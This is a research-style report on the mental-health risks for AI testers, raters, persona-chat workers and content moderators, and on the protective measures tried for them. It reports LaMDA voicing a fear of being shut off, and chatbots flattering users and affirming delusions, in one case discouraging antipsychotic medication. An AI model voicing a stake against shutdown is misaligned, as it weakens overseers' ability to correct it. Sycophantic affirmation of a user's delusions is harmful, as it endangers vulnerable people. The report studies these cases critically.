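People can grow fond of a chatbot while knowing that it is a program, but some workers become unsure what they are talking to. A tester may come to think that the model is conscious, or even a person. A worker may not know whether a human or a machine is writing the messages in a chat. Workers may also not know what their own job is, because nobody has told them whether they are training an AI, testing one or pretending to be one.

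There appears to be no published survey of raters, red-teamers or chatbot testers on uncertainty about what the model is. The evidence about workers comes mainly from press coverage of one engineer and an essay by one Kenyan worker. Clinical reports also describe delusions that developed during chatbot use, but in patients rather than testers.

### The tester who decided that LaMDA was a person

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, volunteered to check whether the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, produced discriminatory or hateful language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) describes his work, some of which was ordinary red-teaming. For example, he tried to make LaMDA adopt the personality of a murderer, which Google did not allow it to do, but he could only get it to adopt the personality of an actor who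 had played one.

Lemoine had to find out whether LaMDA was biased against particular religions, so he talked to it about religion, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022). When he noticed it producing text about its own rights and personhood, he asked for more. He once objected that a robot designed to obey people sounded like a slave, and LaMDA replied with a question about how a butler differed from a slave. When he answered that a butler is paid, LaMDA's reply was that it needed no money because it was an AI. He took this as a sign that it understood its own needs. When he asked what it was afraid of, the reply described a deep fear of being turned off.

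In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google's executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" Google reviewed his claims and told him there was no evidence for them and a good deal against them. In June it put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, after he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoken to a representative of a congressional committee. He later said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google had fired him by the end of July (Prater, 2022, *Google’s AI chatbot—sentient and similar to ‘a kid that happened to know*).

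The transcripts are weak evidence of a mind. A language model is trained on vast amounts of human writing, including many stories about machines that fear death, so a question about fear can prompt a similar answer. The answers also depend heavily on the question. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it did not. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. That may be right, but the same explanation would fit the answers he received equally well.

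Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that most specialists thought Lemoine was wrong. But Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested that large models might be slightly conscious. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the Google managers who dismissed Lemoine's claims, argued in an article that same week that such systems were moving towards consciousness.

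Lemoine's belief is better described as contested than as an illness. He said that he had reached it as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to design experiments to prove it. There is no agreed test for consciousness that could have settled the matter. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults also believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Tiku's profile does not describe sleeplessness, confused speech or an inability to work, though nobody could rule out an illness from a newspaper article.

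Blake Lemoine lost his job of seven years at Google after claiming that its model LaMDA was sentient. Before Google cut off his access, he wrote to 200 colleagues asking them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away. No one replied. A tester who thinks a model can suffer, and whose employer disagrees, may feel responsible for protecting it when nobody else will. That could be distressing whether or not the tester is right.

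### Delusions linked to chatbot use

Psychiatrists have recently described people whose beliefs about a chatbot were part of a serious illness. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) use the term "AI-associated delusions" for persistent false beliefs that a person builds up through long interaction with an AI. They distinguish these from trusting a humanlike system too much, but the two are sometimes hard to tell apart because AI sentience is also a recurring theme in the delusions.

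The review suggests that three features of chatbots may combine to make such beliefs grow. A chatbot tends to copy the user's wording, which helps to build trust. It produces material tailored to the user's history and ideas for as long as the user wants to continue, whereas a friend might get tired, change the subject or object. It also tends to agree with the user (sycophancy). In one set of conversations from 19 users that the review cites, more than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic. The review presents the combined effect as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

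One case shows how this might happen to someone with technical knowledge. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked extensively with language models, though not chatbots, and understood how they functioned. After about 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online, told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging, and reassured her that she was not crazy. She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours.

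She recovered with antipsychotic medication, but the delusions came back three months later, after she had stopped taking it and was again short of sleep. This time they developed largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which suggests it was not the only cause. She was also taking prescription stimulants and had a history of depression and anxiety. Her case is a reason not to assume that technical knowledge protects people, but it can't show that the chatbot would have made a rested, healthy person ill.

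Familiarity with AI at work might make people less wary of it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as getting sleep and not quitting his job suddenly, but it also affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic. He later wrote that he had come to trust it through years of reliable use at home and at work. His doctors considered the drugs the more likely cause of his illness.

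Psychosis worsened by chatbot use appears to be rare among people already receiving mental health care. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at a medical centre in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 such cases, or about one in 7,700. The real number could be higher, because the search found only patients whose clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes.

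The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three of the 28 cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Although 17 of the 28 people were in their first psychotic episode, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. This estimate can't be compared directly with the Tennessee figure because it comes from automated analysis of conversations, includes people who would have been ill anyway and has a different denominator.

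No published case appears to involve a person employed to rate, red-team or test a model. The closest case is a 41-year-old man whom Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, saw in an emergency department. He had been doing freelance work with AI for increasingly long hours, with very little sleep, and had come to feel that "unseen forces" were targeting him because of it. However, he had a history of drug-induced psychosis and was using cannabis and testosterone. The report describes him asking chatbots questions and generating symbols for his writings on "quantum research", but does not indicate that a company was paying him to evaluate a model.

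The lack of cases does not prove that testers are safe. Bergson and colleagues did not report patients' occupations, and a tester who has signed a secrecy agreement may not tell a doctor what the job involves. A single case would not prove much either, because among the hundreds of thousands of people doing this work, some will develop psychosis for unrelated reasons.

There is a little evidence about who might be at risk. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, reviewed 35 publications and found that earlier psychiatric illness, drug use, disturbed sleep and prolonged AI use came up repeatedly. Testing jobs involve prolonged AI use, and night work could disturb sleep. But the habits that make testers less likely to grow attached, such as looking for faults, may also make them less likely than other heavy users to be swayed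 by flattery.

### A human who might be impersonating a machine

Michael Geoffrey Asia had the opposite problem from Lemoine, because his own status was in doubt. *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) describes his time in Nairobi as a "chat moderator". The job was paid persona chat, in which workers write to customers as invented characters, often romantically or sexually, and it did not involve removing posts. The essay is part of the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers research and write about their own industry.

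Asia had trained for air cargo but could not find work in it, so he became a data labeller at Sama. The pay did not cover his family's basic needs, so he also took work with New Media Services, which paid $0.05 a message. He usually had three to five personas available at once. On the same day he might be Jessica, a 24-year-old lesbian student, and Joe, a 30-year-old gay man. Several workers could share one persona, so he often joined a conversation that was already days old. He read back through it quickly so the customer would not notice the change.

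Customers sometimes asked the worker whether he was real, or asked questions that seemed designed to expose a bot. When he later read about AI companions, he concluded that the company was probably using his messages to train them. Then he began to wonder whether the customers believed they had bought an AI girlfriend, which would mean he was pretending to be a machine that was pretending to be human. The company never told him whether either suspicion was correct.

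His suspicion is reasonable, but the details he gives have other explanations. The platform recorded every message and tracked how quickly he replied and how long customers stayed. This data would be useful for training a model, but a company that paid by the message and wanted customers to keep spending would also collect it. Any service where several people share one persona would need smooth handovers between workers. Customers may have asked whether he was real because they knew dating sites contain bots, not because anyone had sold them one.

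In the preface to *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (2025), Asia states as fact that he impersonated and trained AI companions, but in the main text he presents both as suspicions, which nobody has confirmed. His summary of the essay is also more cautious than the preface, saying that he "began to suspect" this and that many colleagues believed the same.

The most striking incident in the essay, which does not depend on whether he was right, happened during one of the platform's periodic checks that its workers were not bots. When the platform asked him to prove that he was human, he panicked and defended the persona instead. He found himself explaining that he was a "real woman" and writing about his periods and his experiences of dating men. He had forgotten that the question was not about gender.

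This resembles an actor failing to come out of a role. It was not a delusion in the psychiatric sense, since he noticed the mistake himself, but he says he began to lose touch with who he was and that the feeling has never left him. The job could plausibly have made this worse than acting would. He had to switch between characters without a pause, and the rules forbade him to tell customers anything true about himself, so for hours at a time he wrote nothing in his own voice.

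He also felt guilty about deceiving lonely people. He was active in his church, and he wrote "I love you" to strangers while his wife and children slept in the same room. They believed that he repaired servers, and a secrecy agreement prevented him from telling his wife what he did. He became withdrawn and began to doubt his own words when he told her he loved her.

Asia interviewed seven colleagues and found similar distress. One said the job had damaged her church ministry. Another said that love now seemed fake and that a partner had left, taking their two-year-old son. These accounts make it less likely that his reaction was unique, but they come from people he knew and chose to interview, and he quotes only a few of them, and briefly. He is also a senior officer of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better conditions, and he wrote the essay partly to make demands of the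 industry. These limits aren't a reason to doubt that he suffered, but they mean the essay can't show how common such suffering is.

It is also hard to tell how much of the harm came from uncertainty about AI. Even if Asia had known that every customer expected a human, he would still have had to lie, write sexual messages he found repugnant and hide the job from his family. But the uncertainty probably added to the harm. He could not tell whether customers were confiding in him or amusing themselves with what they took to be a program, and he feared that he was teaching a machine to manipulate lonely people and eventually replace him.

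Similar doubts could affect testers whose job is more clearly to talk to a model. A red-teamer who insults what they believe is a program might feel very differently after learning that a person typed the replies. No study appears to have examined this, but an employer could remove the doubt by telling workers whether they are talking to a model or a person.

### When the job is to abuse the model

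Telling workers that they are talking to a model does not settle whether it can feel anything, which is the question that troubled Lemoine. Red-teamers sometimes have to threaten, degrade or manipulate a chatbot to see how it responds, and they may worry that they are hurting it. Their distress is real even if the model can't feel anything. This worry differs from guilt about producing harmful text because the possible victim is the model itself. No published study appears to measure how often testers experience it.

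People can take model welfare seriously without believing that present models are conscious. They can argue that nobody knows, that the number of conversations is enormous, and that some precautions take little money or effort. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model suffers when people abuse it. A million abusive test conversations would then carry the same expected harm as 10,000 such conversations with something that certainly suffers. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance, which weakens the argument, but an easy precaution may be worth taking even if the true figure is much lower than 1%. In 2025 Anthropic acted on similar reasoning when it gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations.

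Others think such talk encourages a mistake people are already prone to make. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tiku that machines can now generate words mindlessly, but "we haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them". Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's work on AI ethics, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program, not a person. She worried about how the illusion would affect people as it improved. More recently, Prater's article notes, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman has warned about the growing number of people who are convinced that chatbots are conscious. On this view, a company that asks staff to be considerate to a model officially endorses the illusion.

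A system trained to imitate human writing would probably produce sentences about fear whether or not it felt any. That is a good reason to disregard a model's claims about its feelings, but it does not prove that the model has none. The two sides could therefore agree that a chatbot's plea for mercy gives a tester very little evidence about what it feels, and still disagree about how much caution the remaining uncertainty deserves.

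Staff would need different instructions depending on whether the concern is the model's welfare or workers' false belief that it can suffer. If the model's welfare matters, testers should use no more cruelty than the test requires, stop once they have demonstrated the fault, and have a way to report apparent distress in the model. Automating the abuse would spare the worker but not the model. If the concern is a false belief, a company should explain to staff how a model produces its replies, teach them to record a plea for mercy as output like any other, and avoid saying that a test "hurts" the model. Automating the worst attacks would then solve the whole problem, because only the worker can be harmed.

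A red-teamer who is told that the model might suffer, and then has to spend the day threatening it, could feel worse than one who had never considered the matter. But telling people that the model is only a program may not prevent distress either. Participants in the virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment knew that the person they were shocking was only a program, and still showed stress. A tester who remains uneasy after being told this may feel foolish and keep quiet about it.

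Some protections make sense on either view. An employer can let people decline tasks that consist of abusing a model, and can take their discomfort seriously without accepting their explanation for it. It can also tell them that most specialists in 2022 rejected Lemoine's claim about LaMDA, that the wider question remains disputed, and that a model's own statements can't settle it.

Many technology workers seem to have had little guidance. In focus groups that Díaz and colleagues held in late 2023, the 30 participants had different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what made an AI "humanlike". Where policies were missing, they relied on their own partial knowledge. Only four of them worked on training models, so these findings may not apply to testers.

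Explaining how a chatbot works can also have mixed effects. Yun and colleagues had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion chatbot called Day, which one participant described as having "a mind of its own". The researchers then revealed the hidden instructions that had given Day a goal for each conversation. Some participants felt more in control after learning this, while others felt disenchanted. A similar explanation might relieve a tester who has begun to worry about hurting the model, but it could feel like a loss to one who has grown attached to it.

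## How quotas, secrecy and insecure contracts add to the harm

Disturbing material is probably easier to bear for workers who can take a break after seeing it, talk about it at home and complain without losing their jobs. Quotas, secrecy agreements and insecure contracts make all of this harder. Outsourcing adds to the problem because the company that sets the work often doesn't employ the worker. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and from surveys by unions and campaign groups. These show how the conditions might cause harm, but don't measure how much illness they cause.

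The most detailed research is from Africa. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators, most of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok, and interviewed 15 of them under pseudonyms.

### Quotas

Moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves 19 seconds per item, even if they take no breaks. A moderator in Colombia, quoted in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), said he had to get through 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take under three and a half hours, so either his shift included a lot of other work or one of the numbers is wrong.

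Targets can take away recovery time even when there is little to do. Bogale, who moderates TikTok for Ethiopia, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that his managers track how much of the time he is using the system. If he finishes his videos early, he has to keep opening and refreshing an empty queue to avoid a warning letter.

Quotas also discourage workers from using protections they already have. The international union federation UNI Global Union surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 for *The People Behind the Screens*. Some switched off a tool that blurs violent images because the blurring hid details they needed to label the images correctly, and this lowered their performance scores. Two could block the worst content altogether, but when they did, they received few or no tasks and were not paid for that time.

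Workers who miss a target can lose much of their income. Bonuses make up as much as 70% of some workers' pay, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, and one worker in Ghana said his made up 72%. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, describes moderators in Indonesia whose wellness breaks count against their productivity unless they make up the time with unpaid overtime. In the Philippines, a whole team can lose days off when one member misses a target. This could lead colleagues who might otherwise support one another to put pressure on each other instead.

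Raters and red-teamers have similar problems. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Of the 69% who had an estimated time for each task, more than half said the estimate was often too short to do the work accurately. One worker had two hours to make a model produce harmful output and earned nothing if they failed. A red-teamer paid this way has a financial reason to keep trying more extreme attacks, however unpleasant they are to write.

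Low pay can also leave workers without time to recover. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours annotating pornography frame by frame before each shift as a paid chat persona.

### Secrecy agreements

Contractor firms commonly make workers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal confidential information. The moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed said their NDAs covered the platform's name, the office's location and the kind of content they reviewed. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) quotes a Kenyan labeller, Onyango, who could not tell his family anything and had "kept everything bottled inside". A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025) had nightmares about the content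 but feared that discussing it in therapy would break the agreement.

Not talking about the work could plausibly make people worse. Gauthier and colleagues found more symptoms among international moderators who had told fewer people about the job, though distress can also make people withdraw. Moderators also have reasons for silence that looser NDAs would not remove. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, expected people to judge her for having watched the content she moderated. Jelani, who had moderated for Meta, kept his thoughts from his partner because he feared they would harm her too.

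Workers who can't talk about their work at home depend more on the counsellors their employer provides. All 15 people interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues found their company's wellness programme unhelpful and did not trust it to keep what they said confidential. Some said that private remarks had reached managers. Tanisha, a current TikTok moderator, calculated that the two therapists on her shift could see at most 42 employees a day, out of more than 200. The researchers did not interview counsellors or managers, who might have disputed these accounts.

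Secrecy also makes the harm harder to study. When the campaign group Equidem approached workers for interviews, 75 of 105 in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya declined, and local organisers blamed NDAs. Those who agreed may have been the most distressed or the least afraid, so it is unclear which way this biases the results.

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) is based on interviews with 113 workers who agreed to talk. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee count more than 60 cases of severe psychological harm among them and "another 76 workers" with physical symptoms. These figures add up to more than the number of people interviewed, so the groups must overlap or some people must be counted more than once. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports 60 incidents of psychological harm among 76 workers. Neither count can be used to calculate a rate of illness.

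### Insecure contracts

According to GIZ, many data workers have contracts of less than six months, and some firms in Kenya set contracts to end before workers qualify for regular employment benefits. People who need a renewal every few months have a strong reason to hide symptoms and avoid complaining. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a rater in Texas with complex PTSD said the worst part of handling sensitive content was having to stay silent or risk losing the job. In the same survey, 70% of respondents said employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% thought they would be fired for refusing to sign, and consent given under that threat offers little protection.

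The threat of losing work can be stressful even when the material isn't disturbing. Among the American respondents, 31% had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, described leaving her computer on overnight and starting work at 3 a.m. when well-paid tasks appeared.

Moderators who depend on their employer for the right to stay in a country have more to lose by reporting that the work is making them ill. Several of the African interviewees had moved to another country for the job on short-term work permits. The permits expired while they were still employed, leaving them afraid of the police and unable to visit their families. Badru, a current TikTok moderator, believed that his employer was deliberately failing to file the right documents.

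Workers have some reason to fear retaliation. GlobalLogic, a contractor helping to train Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay and conditions, according to *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025), an AFP report also published by Dawn. The timing does not prove that the complaints led to the dismissals, and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

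Researchers have rarely examined the contracts themselves. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes obtaining some of them by using workers' rights under European data protection law. Researchers can then compare what workers remember with what they signed.

### Who sets the work and who answers for it

The technology company usually sets the moderation rules, software and performance measures, while a contractor employs the workers, according to UNI Global Union. A contractor competing for business has an incentive to promise more output, and its workers get shorter breaks as a result. One American rater said the man in charge of rating projects for Google had told staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project.

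The client may never find out how its targets affect workers. Tanisha said the platform's training stressed wellbeing, but nobody seemed to care once the work began. Zeyneb recalled a manager following a visiting client everywhere, even to the toilet, so that staff could not speak to the client alone. However, Badru had complained directly to client representatives and said nothing changed, so better communication might not be enough.

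In reply to Rojas, a Google spokesman said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for its workers' conditions. Google says it also imposes a code of conduct on suppliers and audits them. Anthropic said it requires subcontractors to follow rules on wellbeing for sensitive work and to pay labellers at least $16 an hour. OpenAI said it has strict rules on safety and pay and acts when subcontractors break them.

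OpenAI also told Equidem that it had investigated the group's claims and found no evidence for them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, pointed to its safety measures and continuing improvements. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, did not reply.

### How distressed the African moderators were

Abdelkadir and colleagues used the CORE-10, the same distress questionnaire that Spence's group used. Of the 134 respondents, 74 (55%) had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, and nine were in the healthy or low range.

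| Group | Respondents | Average distress score (out of 40) | Moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 25.9 | 78% |
| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 21.1 | 47% |
| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 17.2 | 32% |
| All respondents, including seven others | 134 | 21.9 | 55% |

The 47% that the researchers give for all TikTok moderators can only describe the former ones. If it applied to all 78, it would mean 37 people, and adding the 38 from Meta would give 75, one more than the total for the whole sample. The separate counts for current and former TikTok moderators add up to 30 of the 78, or 38%.

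This affects the comparison between the two platforms, because the researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators, fearing the company would be watching them closely. Comparing Meta's 78% with TikTok's 38% therefore mixes the effect of the platform with the effect of having left. It is fairer to compare only former workers, at 78% for Meta and 47% for TikTok, but even these groups differed. Most of the Meta moderators had left in 2023, the year Sama laid off about 260 people, while most of the TikTok moderators had left in 2024 or 2025.

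When the researchers adjusted for several such differences, the gap between the platforms shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But they also adjusted for the use of medication or drugs to cope. Distress may lead to that use, so adjusting for it could hide a real difference.

The average score was about twice the 10.7 that Spence and DeMarco found at one international company. Abdelkadir and colleagues blame working conditions and weak government protection in Africa. Part of the gap is because most of their respondents had left the job, whereas Spence and DeMarco surveyed current staff. But the current TikTok moderators still averaged 17.2, so this can't explain all of it. The African moderators also saw distressing content more often. About two-thirds saw it several times a day, compared with 29% who saw it daily at the international company.

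Recruitment may also have raised the scores. The researchers advertised, with members' help, in moderators' own online groups, many of which have links to unions. People who felt harmed may have been more likely to join or respond. Others may have stayed away because they feared breaking an NDA. The research team included former moderators. This probably helped the team win trust, but the researchers acknowledge that it also influenced how they framed the problem.

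### After the job ends

The data on former workers in this survey are especially useful because most surveys of moderators leave out people who have quit. Among TikTok moderators, those who had left scored almost four points higher than those still working. The difference was moderate (*d* = 0.49), and chance alone would produce one this large only about 4% of the time.

Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting trauma, and some of the interviews support that interpretation. Jelani still had flashbacks, feared blood and had become very protective of his young daughter. Pauline, who had removed videos of rapes and killings, no longer went for evening walks or used Uber. But the survey compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that anyone got worse after leaving. The most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to quit.

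Unemployment is another possible explanation. In the adjusted analysis, former moderators without a new job scored 3.7 points higher for distress than current moderators and 4.1 points higher than former moderators with a new job. Those who had found other work were about as distressed as people still moderating. Losing an income may account for much of the extra distress, although people in better health may also find work more easily.

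Distress showed no clear sign of fading with time, as the number of months since leaving the job had no reliable link with the score. Former moderators also lose whatever support the job provided. When Pauline returned to South Africa, her former employer gave her a Kenyan telephone number for counselling, which she could not afford to call. Nathan, who had moderated for Meta, struggled to explain his experience to employers and believed that moderation firms had blacklisted him for suing.

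### What workers value in these jobs

Many of the American workers who complained to AWU-CWA and TechEquity wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They liked working from home and choosing their hours, which let them look after children or manage an illness. Thirty-four percent reported a disability. One rater had returned to online work after catching COVID three times in a campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time. Others had made friends with colleagues they knew only online.

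Flexible work of this kind often comes with little security. The median survey respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. When asked which benefits they wanted, 63% chose paid wellness time, 51% better health insurance and 35% the ability to opt out of sensitive content. The sample included writers and search raters who may rarely see anything disturbing, so the lower figure for opting out does not show that content matters less. The survey did not measure symptoms, and its organisers recruited through social media and worker networks.

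### Whether conditions or content do more damage

Nobody has measured working conditions and exposure to distressing content well enough to say which does more harm. Abdelkadir and colleagues argue that conditions drive much of the distress, but their statistical analysis included no measure of quotas, secrecy, pay or work permits. The evidence on these comes from what workers said. The analysis did include how often people saw distressing content, and those at the top of that scale scored about five points higher than those at the bottom. In Spence's first survey, by contrast, working conditions appeared to matter far more than exposure.

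Gauthier and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of content. In their Seattle comparison, moderators had more PTSD symptoms than workers with similar pay and hours. No study has isolated the effect of working conditions by giving people the same content under different conditions.

Even a perfect study might not find a single main cause of distress, because a quota also determines how much disturbing content a person sees and how soon the next item arrives. Suppose disturbing content alone raised distress by two points, a strict quota alone also raised it by two, and both together raised it by eight. Removing either one would then lower distress by six points, so each could look like the main cause.

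To separate the effects of disturbing content and quotas, researchers could randomly assign consenting moderators to a disturbing or a milder queue, and to the usual quota or none, with the same guaranteed pay for everyone. Comparing the four groups would show the effect of each factor and whether each makes the other worse. Nobody would have to work under harsher conditions than the job already involves. The researchers would have to record how many items each person saw, because people without a quota would probably see fewer.

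If scores varied as much as they did in the African survey, the study would need roughly 130 people with a quota and 130 without to detect a three-point effect of quotas. Finding out whether quotas make disturbing content more harmful would take about four times as many people. Researchers would also have to test people before they started the job and keep following those who left. Employers would have to release all participants from any NDA that stopped them answering honestly.

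## Which protective measures have been tested, and what they achieve

An employer can keep disturbing material away from people, make it less vivid, warn them about it, train them to cope with it, or treat those who fall ill. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues argue in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (2021) that preventing harm generally does more good than treating it, and that it protects everyone. They base this on research into workplace stress in general. Few controlled studies have tested any of these measures on working moderators, and none appear to have tested them on professional red-teamers.

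### Leaving the material to software

Once someone has viewed an image and identified it as illegal or extreme, software can often spare other people from seeing it. The software turns the image into a short code, called a hash, and compares the hashes of new uploads with those on a list. Microsoft's PhotoDNA does this for child abuse images, and several large platforms share a database of extremist material. People sometimes alter an image to escape detection, so platforms also need software that finds near matches.

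New material needs a trained filter, like the one Kenyan labellers helped OpenAI build, and such filters make mistakes. Park, Kim and colleagues report in *HateBuffer* (2025) that one older model appeared to rank a toxic comment above a harmless one 95% of the time. The figure fell to 73% when researchers allowed for how inconsistently people label the same comment. They also cite X's figures for 2024, when 99.75% of the more than two million hate-speech posts the company removed needed a human moderator.

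Better filters will reduce the total amount of disturbing material that people see, but the remaining moderators may each see more of it. The effect on moderators depends partly on what the company does with their quotas. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten moderators each review 1,000 posts a day, and 500 of the 10,000 posts are disturbing. Each moderator sees 50 disturbing posts on average. A new filter then handles 90% of the harmless posts and 60% of the disturbing ones, leaving 950 harmless posts and 200 disturbing ones. If the company cuts staff so that each moderator still reviews 1,000 posts, a moderator will see about 174 disturbing ones. If it keeps all ten and divides the remaining posts equally, each will see about 20.

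Red-teaming raises a similar problem. Developers can use one model to write attacks on another, which spares people the role-play that sets red-teaming apart from moderation. But Pendse and colleagues warn that automated attacks may miss kinds of harm that are rare in the models' training data. People would then have to look for those harms, and their work could become more consistently disturbing. No study appears to have tested this prediction by comparing red-teamers' health before and after automation.

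### Daily limits, rotation and breaks

A daily limit caps the time a person spends on disturbing material, and rotation moves people between harder and easier work. Neither appears to have been tested in a controlled trial with moderators, raters or red-teamers. The case for both comes mainly from surveys in which people with more exposure had more symptoms, but their results differ on how much the number of hours matters.

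Rotation spreads exposure across more people without reducing the total, so whether it reduces total harm depends on how harm builds up. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, only daily exposure was associated with clearly more distress. If exposure caused that difference, five people who each took the worst queue one day a week would suffer less in total than one person who took it every day. If harm instead rises steadily with every hour of exposure, rotation would only distribute it more fairly.

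Exposure limits are also hard to enforce when nobody knows what content will come up next. When Savio and colleagues tried to group moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs by the severity of their work, they found that teams assigned to milder content still periodically came across seriously harmful material. A limit on time in the "graphic" queue would not have covered that exposure.

According to Pendse and colleagues, some conflict photographers treat traumatic images like radiation and set their own limits on exposure. They learn their warning signs, such as drinking more, becoming tearful, feeling sick or doubting the point of the job, and cut back when these appear. Red-teamers could do the same, but only if they can stop without losing pay. Waiting for symptoms also means cutting back only after too much exposure.

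Researchers have tested break activities, with mixed results. In one experiment, pleasant videos reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents. Park and colleagues report that in another, cute and relaxing images did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text. Savio and colleagues add that experienced moderators in the second study reported more stress. This is a reason for caution about Pendse and colleagues' suggestion to regularly remind red-teamers of the creative and positive things people make with AI.

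### Blurring and greyscale

Blurring hides details such as wounds and facial expressions, and greyscale removes the red of blood. Both should make an image less upsetting, and in small laboratory studies people responded less strongly to blurred or smaller pictures. But moderators need some of the hidden details to make a decision.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested this trade-off on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker classified three pornographic, three violent and three harmless images. Some saw clear images and others saw images with a fixed blur. The rest saw strongly blurred images that they could reveal by moving a slider, clicking, or hovering the mouse over a small area.

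The strongest fixed blur lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points, but the adjustable versions caused no reliable loss. Of the people who used the hover version, 18% said they would feel emotionally drained by such work, compared with 40% of those who saw clear images. The figure for the clicking version was 51%, perhaps because it took so many clicks. People who used the slider were in a more positive mood than those who saw clear images, but none of the adjustable versions reduced negative mood. The task took about 14 minutes, so participants were guessing how drained they would feel after a whole working day.

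Google had already tried both filters on its own moderators. They reviewed ordinary images for two weeks, then either greyscale or blurred ones for two more. Positive mood rose among the 76 who switched to greyscale and fell among the 37 who switched to blurred images, which they found frustrating. Negative mood did not change in either group. Everyone saw the ordinary images first, so the greyscale group may have felt better because they expected the change to help.

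The most careful test comes from Flinders University in Australia. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which American online workers judged whether each of 32 images broke rules based on Facebook's. Most of the images were disturbing, and some showed dead bodies, torture or self-harm. The researchers measured participants' mood and anxiety before and after the task. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

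In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see clear, greyscale or blurred images. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. The researchers calculated that these results were roughly 20 times more likely if the format made no difference than if it did. People who saw blurred images had about 42% more intrusive memories than those who saw clear ones, but the plausible range runs from 6% fewer to about twice as many, so the result doesn't show that blurring does harm.

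In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, as some Facebook moderators can. Seventy per cent chose clear images, most often because they wanted to judge them accurately. Those who chose a filter did no better on anxiety or positive mood, and had about as many intrusive memories (8.8 on average, compared with 9.2). Their negative mood rose slightly less, but the difference was not reliable. They found their intrusive memories more distressing, probably because people who are more sensitive to such images are more likely to choose a filter.

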